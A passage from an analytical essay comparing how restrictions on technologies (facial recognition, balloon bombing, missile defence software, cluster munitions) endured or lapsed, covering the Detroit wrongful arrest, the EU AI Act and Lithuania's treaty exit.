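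Other limits came from particular harms. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a facial recognition program matched his driving licence photograph to a thief on a security video. A 2024 settlement, which a court can enforce for four years, forbids the city's police to arrest anyone based only on a match. New Orleans, by contrast, relaxed its ban on facial recognition in 2022 because violent crime was rising, as a government might relax a limit on weapons during a war.

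The European Union has the broadest rule. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The law's preamble mentions inaccurate and biased results, but it also says that people who feel constantly watched may stop exercising their freedoms. A perfectly accurate program would make people feel more watched, so better accuracy does not satisfy the law.

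### Why some limits lasted

Only the balloon ban and Virginia's law ended as the prediction describes, with an improvement followed by wider use. In the other cases, people either abandoned a limit before the fault was fixed or kept it afterwards.

| Case | Objection | State of the fault | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Bombs fell at random | Airships and aircraft largely solved it within about 15 years | Lapsed in 1904; the 1907 version had little effect |
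| Missile defence | Nobody could test the software realistically | Unsolved for a mass attack | No rule about software; the government returned to a large shield in 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, treaty | Duds, and a failure rate nobody could check | No clear evidence of a solution | 112 parties remain and one has left |
| Cluster munitions, US policy | More than 1% duds | Unsolved in 2017 | Deadline dropped |
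| Facial recognition, companies | Unequal errors, then policing and surveillance | Mostly solved in the best products | Pauses by Amazon and Microsoft continued, while police used other suppliers |
| Facial recognition, Virginia | Errors and lack of control | Best products pass the test | Ban replaced by an accuracy standard |

An objection that nobody can check a system lasts longer than a complaint about a particular fault. Parnas's argument applies to a shield against a mass attack as well today as it did in 1985. But it showed only that trusting the shield would be unjustified, and a government can build something it has no good reason to trust. The campaigners never turned the argument into a rule. The one law that restricted missile defence, the 1972 treaty, was based on the fear that shields would feed an arms race, and the United States later withdrew from it.

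The M85 study had more effect because it came out while governments were still negotiating the rules. It used a fault that engineers might fix to discredit a rule based on failure rates, and the negotiators banned nearly the whole class of weapon. The ban no longer depended on the evidence that had helped to produce it. Similarly, European lawmakers added an objection to surveillance to their case against facial recognition before its errors had been fixed. In both cases, by the time anyone could say the technology had improved, the coalition had either a second reason for restraint or a rule that did not mention reliability.

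Moral arguments alone did less to sustain restraint. Den Beer Poortugael's 1899 complaint about treachery made no difference once airships could be steered. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions after spending years urging other countries to give them up.

The treaty may also have succeeded because most of its members find it easy to keep. Most of the 112 parties have no enemy on their border who uses cluster munitions, and many never owned any. Lithuania is one of the few members to have faced a serious test, and it left. If several others in its position stay, that would be better evidence that the rule itself restrains them.

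A treaty's exit rules may matter as much as the reasons states joined it. The 1907 balloon declaration stopped applying as soon as a state outside it joined a war, which is when a government is most tempted to use a banned weapon. The cluster munitions treaty instead requires six months' notice, and a member that is fighting a war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Lithuania therefore had to leave in peacetime, with a public vote and a written explanation that others could check and dispute. Under the 1 per cent limit on failure rates that some governments had wanted in 2008, it could have stayed in the treaty and bought any bomblet whose manufacturer claimed to meet the standard.
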